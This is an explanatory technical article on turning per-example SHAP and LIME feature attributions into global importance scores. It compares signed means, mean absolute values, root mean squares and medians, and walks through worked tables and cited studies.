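# Turning Local Feature Attributions into Global Importance Scores: Absolute Values, Medians and Zeros

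## Local attributions and the table that is pooled

A predictive model takes a set of inputs, or features, and returns a number, such as the probability that a patient has the flu or the sale price of a house. Many widely used models, including large ensembles of decision trees and deep neural networks, perform so many operations that nobody can tell a feature's role from the parameters. Feature attribution is a popular way to describe that role for one prediction. It gives each feature a signed number, its attribution, that measures how far the feature moved the prediction up or down relative to some reference.

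To describe a whole model, people compute attributions for many examples, combine each feature's attributions into a single global importance score, and rank the features by that score. They usually average the absolute values of the attributions. Other ways of combining the same attributions can produce a different ranking.

The simplest case is a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, point out that the coefficient describes the model as a whole, while the coefficient times the feature's value is a reasonable attribution for one example. That product measures the feature's contribution relative to a value of zero, but other baselines are possible. Suppose a model adds $2,000 to the price of a house for every square metre. The size of a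 100-square-metre house then has an attribution of $200,000 relative to zero, or $20,000 relative to an average house of 90 square metres. Both figures are correct for the baseline they use.

### Shapley values and SHAP

In most other models, the effect of a feature depends on which features are already in place. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) illustrates this with a toy sickness score. The score is 5 if a patient has only a fever or only a cough, 2 if the patient has both, and 0 if the patient has neither. For a patient with both symptoms, the fever contributes +5 if it is added first, raising the score from 0 to 5, but −3 if it is added after the cough, lowering the score from 5 to 2.

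The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in game theory in 1953 to divide a payoff among players, settles the matter by averaging over all orders. The fever gets (5 − 3)/2 = 1. The cough gets 1 by the same reasoning, and the two add up to the score of 2. For any number of features the rule is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|D|-|S|-1)!}{|D|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

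Here $D$ is the set of all features and $|D|$ is how many there are. The sum runs over every group $S$ of features that leaves out feature $i$, including the empty group. $v(S)$ is the model's output given only the features in $S$, so the square bracket is the change in output when feature $i$ joins the group. The fraction in front of it is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. These shares add up to one, so $\phi_i$ is a weighted average of the changes. With two features, both weights are one half, as in the fever example.

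Lundberg and Lee applied this rule to single predictions and called their method SHAP, for Shapley additive explanations. The resulting attributions are called SHAP values. Exact computation quickly becomes demanding because the number of groups doubles with every added feature, so software either samples the groups or exploits the structure of a particular type of model. Chen and colleagues count 24 algorithms, which differ in how they estimate the sum and in what they substitute for a missing feature.

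### The reference value

Most models cannot run with missing inputs, so computing $v(S)$ requires a substitute value for every feature outside $S$. This substitute is called the reference value, or baseline. It may be one fixed value per feature or a distribution of values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives zero and the population mean as common fixed choices.

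A fixed reference makes computation easy, but it is also easy to choose badly. Chen and colleagues take a linear model with a feature for gender and explain its prediction for a man, using zero as the reference. If the data code men as 0, the man's value equals the reference and gender gets an attribution of zero. If the data code men as 1, gender gets −10, although the model and the person are the same. Using the mean as the reference removes the discrepancy in this example, but it compares the man with someone half male and half female. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that tabular data rarely offer a neutral reference point. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) cites Google's guidance to use a single reference only where some value is informative to compare against.

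The alternative is to draw the filler from data and average the results. Marginal SHAP draws it from real rows, ignoring the features already in place, which amounts to averaging the attributions computed against many fixed references. Conditional SHAP draws only values that fit with the features in place, so that a tall person is not given a toddler's weight. Lundberg and Lee originally defined SHAP conditionally, but conditional distributions are hard to estimate. Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, report that the marginal version has since become dominant, including in the most common software packages.

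One property of Shapley values that matters for pooling is that the attributions for an example add up to its prediction minus the average prediction over the reference data. With a single fixed reference, they add up to the prediction minus the model's output at that reference. In both cases, a row of SHAP values accounts for the whole difference between the prediction and the reference value.

The other property is that a feature that never changes the output gets an attribution of zero. This holds for fixed and marginal references but can fail for conditional ones. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) shows this with a model that squares one feature, *y*, and ignores another, *x*. In the data, the rare value *x* = 5 occurs only together with *y* = 5, so learning *x* reveals *y*, and the conditional method gives each feature about 11.25. The paper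 also describes a linear model of diabetes progression that used only three of its ten features, yet conditional SHAP gave non-zero attributions to the other seven. Chen and colleagues observe that this behavior may be welcome to someone checking whether a model relies on a protected trait through correlated features. It is unhelpful to someone who wants to know which inputs the model actually uses.

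### LIME

LIME, the other widely known method, was introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016). It explains a prediction by imitating the model near the example. It makes many altered copies of the example, for instance by deleting random words from a document, and runs the model on each copy. It then fits a simple linear model to the results, in which copies that resemble the original count more. The coefficients are the LIME weights. To keep the explanation readable, the text version limits it to a fixed number of words and gives every other word a weight of zero. Weights can be positive or negative. In the paper's medical illustration, sneezing and headache count towards a diagnosis of flu, and the absence of fatigue counts against it. LIME also uses a reference. For text, it compares a word's presence with its absence, and for images, it replaces a removed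 patch with an average of neighbouring pixels. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's standard settings do not reproduce Shapley values, so its weights need not add up to the prediction.

### The attribution table

Running either method on many examples produces an attribution table, with one row per example and one column per feature. The lecture slides *Global SHAP* from SLDS LMU, a teaching group in Munich, introduce it in just this way and then obtain the global scores by averaging absolute values column by column. In symbols, if $\phi_{ij}$ is the attribution of feature $j$ in row $i$ and there are $n$ rows, the usual score is

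$$I_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |\phi_{ij}|$$

This is the mean absolute attribution. The formula combines choices about what to do with the signs, which statistic to take, and which rows to count. According to the *heatmap plot* page of its documentation, the SHAP software package orders features by `abs.mean(0)` by default. Here `abs` removes the signs, `mean` is the statistic, and `0` means that the calculation runs down the rows. Replacing `mean` with `max` ranks the features by their largest absolute attribution.

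Whether signs are removed before or after averaging matters as much as whether they are removed at all. *Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction* (2026) computes two scores from the same table. The first averages the signed attributions and then takes the absolute value, which gives less weight to features that push predictions in both directions. The second removes the signs first, so it picks out the most active features regardless of direction.

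As for the statistic, some commercial software has offered a menu. AWS's *Create a SHAP Baseline for Models in Production*, a guide to Amazon's tool for explaining models, lists the mean of absolute values, the mean of squared values and the median. The guide describes the last as the median of the SHAP values themselves, with no mention of removing signs, so switching from mean to median in that menu changes two things at once. (Amazon no longer accepts new customers for the tool, according to AWS's *Feature Attributions that Use Shapley Values*.)

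The choice of rows tends to get the least attention, and the formula does not specify which $n$ examples to use. *Decoding Extrahepatic Targeting of Lipid Nanoparticles with Interpretable Machine Learning* (2026) averages over test examples held out from training, whereas many common tools average over the training data. An analyst can also split the rows into groups. For example, one plot in SHAP's *bar plot* documentation scores each feature separately for men and women in a model that predicts income from census data.

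Pooling is nearly as old as LIME. Ribeiro and colleagues stored the absolute values of the weights in a table of this kind, which they called an explanation matrix. They scored each word by the square root of its column total and used the scores to pick a few varied examples for a person to inspect. Feature rankings became prominent as an end product with SHAP.

### A table with ten rows

A small invented table makes the consequences of these choices easy to follow. It has four features, A to D, and ten examples.

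| Row | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.3 | 4.1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 2 | +0.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 3 | +0.3 | 0.1 | −0.8 | 0.2 |
| 4 | +0.3 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 5 | +0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 6 | −0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 7 | −0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 8 | −0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 9 | −0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 10 | −0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 |

Feature A always shifts the prediction by the same amount, up in half the rows and down in the other half. B has almost no effect except in row 1, where it dominates. C has a recorded value only in rows 2 to 4. In the other seven rows, the reference value replaces the missing one, so C does not differ from the reference and its attribution is zero. D has the same small attribution in every row.

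The entries are SHAP values against one fixed reference, so each row sums to the model's prediction minus its output at the reference. Row 1 sums to 4.6 and row 3 to -0.2. Rows 6 to 10 sum to exactly zero, so the model gives these examples the same prediction as the reference, even though three features have nonzero SHAP values.

No such rule applies to the columns, and their averages need not be zero. They would be zero if the reference were the ten rows themselves. The simplest case is Lundberg and Lee's formula for linear models with independent features, where the attribution is the coefficient times the feature's value minus its average. Those differences sum to zero over the data that supply the average. The same holds for marginal SHAP on any model, because swapping an example with its reference row flips the sign of every attribution, so the attributions cancel over all pairs of rows.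 D could not be 0.2 everywhere under such a reference, since a constant column that averages to zero has to be zero throughout. It can be 0.2 everywhere with a fixed reference, which means that all ten examples differ from the reference on that feature, to the same effect.

### How common the default is

The best direct evidence on what practitioners do with such tables is a small set of interviews reported in *Summarize with Caution* (Okeson, Caruana and colleagues, 2021). The interviews took place in the summer of 2020 with ten machine-learning developers in fields such as medicine, finance and retail, nine of whom had experience with SHAP. Although the interviews covered interpretability tools in general and were not designed to ask about global scores, all ten developers mentioned using mean absolute attributions. They used them to get a sense of what a model had learned, check that the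 top features were the ones they expected, choose features to study more closely, and explain the model to others.

They did so with some misgivings. One of them called ranking by importance a "somewhat arbitrary way to do things" but still thought it could show whether a model was relying on reasonable features. Some worried that the average understates the importance of a feature that is rare but has a large influence when present, roughly like C in the table above. Okeson and colleagues then showed rankings based on other statistics to seven of the ten developers.

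The count of ten out of ten does not support an estimate for practitioners at large. The researchers recruited participants partly through message boards at their own institution and partly by writing to people who had blogged about or contributed code to SHAP or a similar package, InterpretML. Such people are more likely than most to use the packages' default plots, and SHAP's default plot shows the mean absolute attribution.

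Mazza, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, reviewed 75 studies that used AI to predict outcomes for intensive-care patients with sepsis and found that 64 reported some method of explanation. SHAP was the most common method, and the explanation was usually a global ranking of features. The review does not count how often each statistic was used to produce these rankings. Among methodological papers, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *φ-Table*, describe averaging absolute values as the common way to build a global SHAP ranking, and Whitehouse and colleagues name the mean absolute and the mean squared SHAP value as the two most common scores. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025) also mentions proposals to pool LIME weights into global scores.

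## Why attributions are made positive before they are averaged

The average of a feature's signed SHAP values is usually zero or close to it, whether or not the feature is important, because SHAP values measure departures from an average, and the positive and negative departures cancel.

In the house-price model that adds $2,000 per square metre, positive and negative attributions can cancel when averaged. Suppose the data contain three houses of 70, 90 and 110 square metres, which also serve as the reference. Their average size is 90, so the attributions for size are −$40,000, $0 and +$40,000, and their signed mean is zero. If the model added $20,000 per square metre instead, every attribution would be ten times as large, but the signed mean would still be zero. The mean absolute attribution would rise from about $26,700 to about $267,000, as it should.

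A feature's deviations from its average sum to zero, and they still sum to zero when multiplied by the model's coefficient for that feature, $\beta_j$, however large the coefficient is.

### Cancellation in other models

The same argument works for any model with independent features, once the functional ANOVA decomposition has split the model into parts that each average to zero. The decomposition starts with the average prediction, $f_\varnothing$. The part for feature 1, $f_1$, is the average prediction among examples with a given value of feature 1, minus $f_\varnothing$. The part for features 1 and 2 together, $f_{12}$, is the average prediction among examples with given values of both, minus $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_\varnothing$. Larger groups follow the same pattern, and the parts add up to the model's prediction.

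*Statistical Aspects of SHAP* works through the case of three independent features and finds that the SHAP value of feature 1 is

$$\phi_1 = f_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}(f_{12}+f_{13}) + \tfrac{1}{3}f_{123}$$

A feature therefore gets all of its own part, half of each part it shares with one other feature, and a third of the part that all three share. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (2026) identifies each part with a "Harsanyi dividend" from game theory, which is what a group of players produces beyond what its smaller subgroups produce. The Shapley value divides each dividend equally among the group's members. Every part averages to zero over the data, so any weighted sum of the parts, including $\phi_1$, also averages to zero.

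*Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022) uses the function $x_1 + x_2 + 2x_1x_2$ as an example. If both features are +1 or −1, independently and with equal probability, the function decomposes into $x_1$, $x_2$ and $2x_1x_2$, and the SHAP value of the first feature is $x_1 + x_1x_2$.

| First feature | Second feature | Output | SHAP value, first | SHAP value, second |
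|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| +1 | −1 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| −1 | +1 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both columns of SHAP values average to zero, and both have a mean absolute attribution of 1.

Taking absolute SHAP values also cannot undo a cancellation within the second row. The first feature's own part is +1 there and its half of the interaction is −1, so its SHAP value is zero before any averaging. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* suggests either taking the absolute value of each share before adding them up, which raises the first feature's score from 1 to 2, or scoring interactions separately. Both options require estimating the individual parts, whose number doubles with every added feature.

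### Dependent features

Real features are rarely independent. According to *Statistical Aspects of SHAP*, SHAP values are always equal shares of Harsanyi dividends, but those dividends are functional ANOVA components only when the features are independent. When features are dependent, the dividends can overlap, and in marginal SHAP individual dividends need not average to zero.

The SHAP values themselves still average to zero. For marginal SHAP, this is because swapping the explained row and the reference row flips every sign, as in the ten-row table. This holds even when the features within a row are dependent.

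For example, if the two features in the function above have mean zero, variance one and correlation $c$, then under marginal SHAP the first feature's own part is $x_1 - 2c$, which averages $-2c$. Its half of the interaction is $x_1x_2 + c$, which averages $+2c$. The two averages cancel, so the sum of the two parts averages zero.

The proof is shorter for conditional SHAP. The value of a group of features is the average prediction among examples that match the explained example on those features. Averaged over all explained examples, this value equals the overall average prediction, whichever features are in the group. Adding a feature to a group therefore doesn't change its average value.

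Correlation does change what an interaction means in conditional SHAP. Suppose a model adds two features, $x$ and $y$, that have mean zero, equal variance, a joint normal distribution and correlation $\rho$. Because $x$ carries information about $y$, the part for $x$ is $(1+\rho)x$, and the part for $y$ is $(1+\rho)y$. These sum to $(1+\rho)(x+y)$ instead of the prediction $x+y$, so the pair gets a correction of $-\rho(x+y)$, although the model contains no interaction. *InstaSHAP* (2025) calls such terms redundant interactions, to distinguish them from synergistic ones. The SHAP value of $x$ is $x + \rho(x-y)/2$, which again averages to zero.

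Software often uses a random subset of the data as the reference, so signed means are near zero rather than exactly zero. Ranking features by these means would mostly rank them by sampling error.

### Absolute values and squares

Two common ways to stop the cancellation are to average the absolute values of the attributions and to average their squares. Taking the square root of the average square gives the root mean square, which is in the attributions' original units.

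For a linear model, both have simple formulas. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, give the mean absolute attribution when a feature follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma_j$:

$$I_j = |\beta_j|\,\sigma_j\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80\,|\beta_j|\,\sigma_j$$

The factor 0.80 is the average distance of a standard normal variable from zero. Because the score multiplies the coefficient by the feature's spread, it is the same whether size is recorded in square metres or square feet. A feature with a large coefficient also gets a low score if it hardly varies. This makes the score sensible for describing what moved the predictions in these data, but it can mislead someone who wants to know what would happen if the feature changed a lot.

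The root mean square for the same model is $|\beta_j|\sigma_j$, whatever the shape of the distribution. The mean absolute attribution does depend on the shape:

| Distribution of the feature | Mean absolute attribution divided by root mean square |
|---|---|
| Yes/no, half the examples each | 1.00 |
| Uniform | 0.87 |
| Normal | 0.80 |
| Yes/no, "yes" in 1% of examples | 0.20 |

If all features are normally distributed, the two scores differ by a constant factor and give the same ranking. The rankings can differ when some features are skewed. For example, a yes/no feature that applies to 1% of examples has a large attribution in those examples and a tiny one in the rest, and squaring gives the large attributions much more weight.

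Dibaeinia and Sinha (2023), in *CIMLA*, argue for the root mean square. Their tool looks for genes whose regulation differs between two groups, such as healthy people and people with Alzheimer's disease. It trains one model on each group, computes SHAP values from both models for the same cells, and takes the root mean square of the differences. They reason that analysts already measure importance in a linear model by the absolute size of its coefficient, after rescaling all features to a variance of one. This rescaling makes $\sigma_j = 1$, so the root mean square equals $|\beta_j|$. They then extend the choice to nonlinear models.

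This is a reasonable argument for consistency with linear regression, but it does not show that the root mean square ranks features better. If all the rescaled features are normal, the mean absolute attribution also recovers the coefficients, up to a common factor of 0.80. For the rare yes/no feature, the choice between the two depends on whether one thinks a large effect on few examples should count as much as a moderate effect on many. In 15 simulated comparisons with strong confounding, CIMLA found changed regulation more accurately than methods based on correlations between genes. Those methods differ from CIMLA in much more than the pooling step, so the result is little evidence on whether squares work better than absolute values.

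### The link to explained variance

Squares are also useful because the mean square of a column equals its variance when the signed mean is zero. Variance is the usual measure in sensitivity analysis, which studies how uncertainty in a model's inputs affects its output.

Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti (2024), in *The many Shapley values for explainable artificial intelligence*, set out the main measures. For independent features, the functional ANOVA parts are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of the output. These variances are called Sobol' indices. A Shapley effect divides each of them equally among the features involved. In symbols, with $\sigma_S^2$ for the variance of the part belonging to group $S$, the Shapley effect of feature $i$ is

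$$\sum_{S \ni i} \frac{\sigma_S^2}{|S|}$$

The mean squared SHAP value looks similar but is not the same. Each SHAP value contains $1/|S|$ of a part, and squaring turns this into $1/|S|^2$:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{r=1}^{n}\phi_{ri}^2 \;\approx\; \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{\sigma_S^2}{|S|^2}$$

The two sides are equal if the average runs over the whole population. Shapley effects and mean squared SHAP values agree if the model has no interactions. Otherwise, the mean square gives interactions less weight. In the example $x_1 + x_2 + 2x_1x_2$ with values of ±1, the output has a variance of 6. The Shapley effects are 3 and 3, which account for all of it. The mean squared SHAP values are 2 and 2, which leave 2 unaccounted for because the two columns of SHAP values are correlated.

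*Regional Explanations* (2026) notes that Shapley effects can be read as percentages of the output's variance, while the meaning of local Shapley values is less clear. Anyone who wants to say that a feature "explains 30% of the variation in predictions" should therefore compute Shapley effects rather than square an existing table of SHAP values. According to Borgonovo and colleagues, the squaring has to happen earlier. One first squares the gap between the average prediction given a group of features and the overall average, then applies Shapley's rule to these squares, and finally averages over examples to get the Shapley effect. This also works for dependent features.

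As with SHAP values, a model's positive and negative partial derivatives can cancel when sensitivity analysts average them over many inputs. Borgonovo and colleagues list the same two remedies for this, the mean absolute derivative and the mean squared derivative.

### The ten-row table again

These are the scores for the ten-row table from the previous section.

| Feature | Signed mean | Mean absolute attribution | Root mean square |
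|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.30 |
| C | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

B ranks first in every column, but the order of the rest changes. The ranking is B, D, C, A by the signed mean; B, A, C, D by the mean absolute attribution; and B, C, A, D by the root mean square.

Feature A moves the prediction by 0.3 in every row, but its signed mean is zero because the positive and negative values cancel. Replacing the mean absolute value with the root mean square raises C's score relative to A's, because C's only three non-zero entries are large. It also increases B's lead over A from a factor of 1.7 to a factor of 4.3. Row 1 supplies 82% of B's sum of absolute values and more than 99% of its sum of squares, so B's root mean square depends almost entirely on that row.

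For any column, the absolute value of the signed mean is at most the mean absolute attribution, which is at most the root mean square. The first two are equal if no entries have opposite signs, as with B and D. The last two are equal if all entries have the same absolute value, as with A and D. Reporting all three takes little extra computation, and a large gap between any two is a reason to look at the column's individual entries.

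### The absolute value of the mean

Averaging first and then removing the sign also gives a non-negative score, but positive and negative attributions still cancel in the average. The rankings by signed mean above would stay the same, with A still at zero.

*Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction* uses this score alongside the usual mean absolute attribution. Its method is meant to shrink large time series datasets, such as recordings from many sensors, before they are used to train models that need a lot of compute. It trains a fast classifier and computes attributions for up to 50 examples per class, or up to 100 if each example is a single series. It then ranks the channels or time windows by each score, cuts each ranking where the scores level off, and keeps only the channels or windows that remain in both rankings. In the ten-row table, the top two features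 are B and D by one score and B and A by the other, so keeping only those in both pairs would leave B.

The results below are from a synthetic test of the procedure on 40 channels, 20 of them informative. The attributions came from either ablation, which replaces one feature at a time with the reference, or sampled Shapley values. The reference was either all zeros or an average of the typical series for each class. Accuracy is the average over three classifiers retrained on the selected channels. ECP is an existing method that selects channels by how far apart the classes lie.

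| Method | Informative channels kept | Uninformative channels kept | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation, class average | 19 | 0 | 0.735 |
| Shapley, class average | 9 | 0 | 0.658 |
| Ablation, zeros | 4 | 0 | 0.586 |
| Shapley, zeros | 2 | 0 | 0.555 |
| ECP | 12 | 17 | 0.634 |

On four real datasets with many channels, the procedure discarded 80% to 89% of the channels on average. Mean accuracy with the remaining channels was between 0.665 and 0.692, compared with 0.665 when all channels were used.

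These are good results for the procedure as a whole, but they don't show which score is better. The study reports only the channels that both scores selected, so we can't tell how many either would have kept alone. Requiring both scores to agree makes the selection stricter, which is consistent with the synthetic test, where no uninformative channels were selected but three of the four versions lost more than half of the informative ones. All four versions pool in the same way, so the differences between them come from the attribution method and the reference.

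### When a signed mean is informative

The signed mean is zero only when the explained examples and the reference come from the same data. When they differ, the signed mean is informative. In a linear model, it equals the feature's coefficient times the difference between the feature's average among the explained examples and its reference value. For example, if a bank explained the predictions for applicants from one city against a reference of all applicants, the signed mean for income would show how much income raises or lowers that city's scores on average.

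D in the ten-row table is such a case. Its score of 0.2 does not reflect any differences among the examples. If the model is additive, using the ten rows as the reference instead subtracts each column's mean from its entries. D's score then drops to zero, while B's mean absolute attribution rises from 0.5 to 0.72. The scores therefore still depend on the choice of reference after signs are removed.

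A signed mean can also be informative when the explained output depends on the correct answer. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) explains the probability that a classifier assigns to each example's true class. The signed means then add up to the model's accuracy minus the accuracy it would have without using any features. Accuracy here means how often a class drawn at random from the predicted probabilities would be correct. If the model assigns the true class a probability of 0.8 on average, and 0.5 when it receives a random other example's features, the signed means add up to 0.3. They do not cancel, because the true class stays that of the explained example even when other examples supply the features. A negative signed mean shows that the feature makes the model less accurate on average, which taking absolute values would hide.

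### What is lost with the sign

A mean absolute attribution doesn't show whether a feature raises or lowers predictions, and the signed mean usually doesn't either. In the house-price example, size has negative attributions for small houses and positive ones for large houses, even though the predicted price always rises with size. If the predicted price fell with size instead, the signs would be reversed, but the signed mean would still be zero. To find the direction, one has to plot the attributions against the feature's values or compute the correlation between them.

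Some important features have no overall direction. Kim and colleagues prove this with a model that adds a multiple of $x_1^2$, centred to average zero, to a multiple of $x_2$. If both features are standard normal and both multiples are 1, the mean absolute attributions are about 0.97 for $x_1$ and 0.80 for $x_2$. But the best straight-line fit to the model's output has a coefficient of one for $x_2$ and zero for $x_1$, the more important feature. The coefficient for $x_1$ is zero because predictions rise equally as $x_1$ moves away from zero in either direction.

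One proposed method selects features by mean absolute attribution, then fits a linear model to the original model's predictions using those features. A table lists each feature's importance score separately from its coefficient, with the coefficient's uncertainty, and reports how well the linear model reproduces the predictions. If the fit is poor, the coefficients are a weak guide to what the original model does, and a plot would be more useful.

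Removing signs has a statistical cost as well: random errors in the attributions no longer cancel, which pushes scores upwards.

### Columns that belong together

The order of operations also matters when several columns represent one variable. Many models use a categorical variable, such as a house's region, as one yes/no column per category. To score the whole variable, one should add its columns' signed attributions within each row before taking the absolute value. Adding the columns' mean absolute attributions instead can overstate the variable's importance, because the absolute value of a sum is never more than the sum of the absolute values.

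Suppose houses are split equally among three regions, and a linear model adds $30,000 for the north, subtracts $30,000 for the east and leaves the south unchanged. For a house in the north, the north column has an attribution of +$20,000, and the east column has +$10,000 because the house lacks the deduction that a third of houses get. The column attributions sum to +$30,000 for this house, zero for a house in the south and −$30,000 for one in the east, so the mean absolute attribution of region is $20,000. Scoring the columns separately gives about $13,300 for north, zero for south and $13,300 for east, or about $26,700 in total.

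The error can be much larger, because it depends on an arbitrary detail of the coding. Adding $100,000 to all three coefficients and subtracting it from the model's constant term changes neither the predictions nor the row totals, so region still scores $20,000. But the separate column scores now add up to about $133,000.

Adding signed attributions before making them positive is less obviously right when the columns are different things that happen to form a group. The time-series study averages the signed attributions of all time points in a channel before it compares channels, so a channel that raises the prediction early and lowers it later can end up with a score near zero. This is fine for measuring the channel's net effect on each prediction, but not for finding out whether the model uses the channel at all.

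When a model has interactions between the group and other features, summing the SHAP values of the group's features can also give a different answer from computing one SHAP value for the whole group.

### The scale of the output

A classifier's output can be expressed in several ways, and the choice affects the scores even before pooling. Logistic regression, for example, adds up its features to get the log-odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$, and converts these into a probability $p$. A bank may then use the probability to decide whether to accept or reject. One can compute SHAP values for any of these three outputs.

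The conversion from log-odds to probability is steep near a probability of one half and almost flat near zero and one. Moving the log-odds from 0 to 1 raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.73. Moving them three times as far, from 6 to 9, raises it by only about 0.002. A feature that mainly affects near-certain cases can therefore rank high on the log-odds scale and low on the probability scale.

Kumar and Chandran measured the effect in simulations with a million examples and two independent, normally distributed features. They divided the first feature's mean absolute attribution by the second's. In the table below, a feature's spread is its coefficient times its standard deviation, and the average log-odds are zero.

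| Spread of the two features | Ratio on log-odds | Ratio on probability | Ratio on decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 and 0.01 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 6.26 |
| 5 and 1 | 5.00 | 6.41 | 6.26 |
| 500 and 100 | 5.00 | 6.28 | 6.26 |

On log-odds, the ratio is always 5, as the formula for normal features predicts. When the spread is tiny, all probabilities are close to one half, where the conversion from log-odds is nearly a straight line, so probabilities give the same ratio. When the spread is huge, almost every probability is close to zero or one and works like a yes-or-no decision. In between, the first feature looks 28% more important relative to the second on the probability scale than on log-odds.

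The two features never changed order in these averages, but they did in some individual examples. With spreads of 2 and 1, switching between log-odds and probabilities changed which feature mattered more in 3.5% of examples, and changed the sign of an attribution in 6.5%. Both percentages were higher when the average log-odds were 1 instead of 0.

Kumar and Chandran recommend explaining the output that people will use. A bank that estimates default rates should explain probabilities, and one that wants to understand its rejections should explain the decision. But attributions for a yes/no decision jump at the cut-off, so two nearly identical applicants on either side of it can have very different attributions.

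## Medians and resistance to outliers

In the ten-row table, B has the highest mean absolute attribution because of its 4.1 in row 1. If a misplaced decimal point turned that value into 41, the mean would rise from 0.5 to 4.19, and larger entries would raise it without limit. B's median absolute attribution would stay at 0.1, because the median of ten values is the midpoint between the fifth and sixth smallest, and both are 0.1 whatever row 1 contains.

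Statisticians measure this resistance by the breakdown point, the share of values that must be wrong before they can push a statistic arbitrarily far. The breakdown point is 0% for the mean and 50% for the median. In a column of ten rows, errors in any four cannot push the median outside the range of the other six, but errors in five can push it outside the range of the other five.

| Feature | Mean absolute attribution | Median absolute attribution | Median with signs kept |
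|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The mean ranks the features B, A, C, D, and the median ranks them A, D, B, C. The median's order suits someone who wants to know what matters in a typical example, because D moves the prediction more than B does in nine rows out of ten.

### Squared and absolute distance

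The mean and the median both replace a column with the number closest to its entries, but the mean minimises the sum of squared distances and the median minimises the sum of absolute distances. For B's absolute values, the squared distances add up to 14.4 from the mean of 0.5 and to 16 from the median of 0.1. The absolute distances add up to 7.2 from the mean and 4 from the median.

A small step up from 0.1 gets closer to one entry and further from the other nine, so the sum of absolute distances grows. It grows by the same amount whether the large entry is 4.1 or 41. With squared distances, a step towards an entry reduces the sum by more when that entry is further away, so a single distant entry can outweigh the other nine. In *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, Bhatt, Weller and Moura apply the same reasoning to combining the outputs of several attribution methods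 for one prediction. They get the mean for each feature when they minimise squared distance, and the median when they minimise absolute distance.

The median also makes the choice between absolute values and squares almost irrelevant. Squaring positive numbers doesn't change their order, so the middle square is the square of the middle absolute value, and both give the same ranking. (With an even number of rows, averaging the two middle values can cause small differences.)

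The median still depends on whether the signs are removed first. Half of A's entries are +0.3 and half are −0.3, so the signed median is zero, and taking its absolute value afterwards leaves it at zero. If one negative entry turned positive, the signed median would jump to +0.3. The signed median among Amazon's options would have this problem.

Medians are less precise than means when the data have no outliers. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026), which averages importance scores over retrained copies of a model, gives the standard result that the median of normally distributed values needs about 57% more observations than the mean to be equally precise. The difference is larger for absolute values. For a normally distributed feature in a linear model, the median absolute attribution needs about 2.4 times as many rows as the mean absolute attribution to reach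 the same relative precision.

### AICO: the median change in loss

Giesecke, Horel and Jirachotkulthorn (2026), in *AICO*, build a complete method around the median. AICO, short for "add-in covariates", uses examples that the model did not see in training. For each one, it computes the model's loss, which measures how wrong the prediction is, such as the squared error. It then masks one feature by replacing its value with a reference value, and computes the loss again. The effect of feature $j$ in example $i$ is the increase:

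$$\Delta_{ij} = L\bigl(f(x_i \text{ with feature } j \text{ masked}),\,y_i\bigr) - L\bigl(f(x_i),\,y_i\bigr)$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x_i$ contains the example's features, $y_i$ is the correct answer and $L$ is the loss. The reference for a continuous feature is its average in the training data. For a yes/no feature it is the opposite value, and for other discrete features it is the most common value other than the example's own. The feature's global score is the median of its effects.

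The effects form a table like the attribution table, but their signs have a different meaning. A negative SHAP value means that a feature lowered the prediction, which may have made it better or worse, whereas a negative AICO effect means that the model would have done better with the reference value than with the true one. AICO therefore keeps the signs. If a model gives a little weight to pure noise, masking the noise makes some predictions worse and others better, and the median effect is near zero or slightly below. Taking absolute values would turn the same effects into a positive score.

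AICO descends from LOCO ("leave one covariate out"). *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2016) proposed retraining the model without a feature and measuring how much the prediction error rises. *Bootstrapping and Sample Splitting For High-Dimensional, Assumption-Free Inference* (2016) defined a version that uses the median rise in absolute error. AICO masks each feature instead of retraining the model without it.

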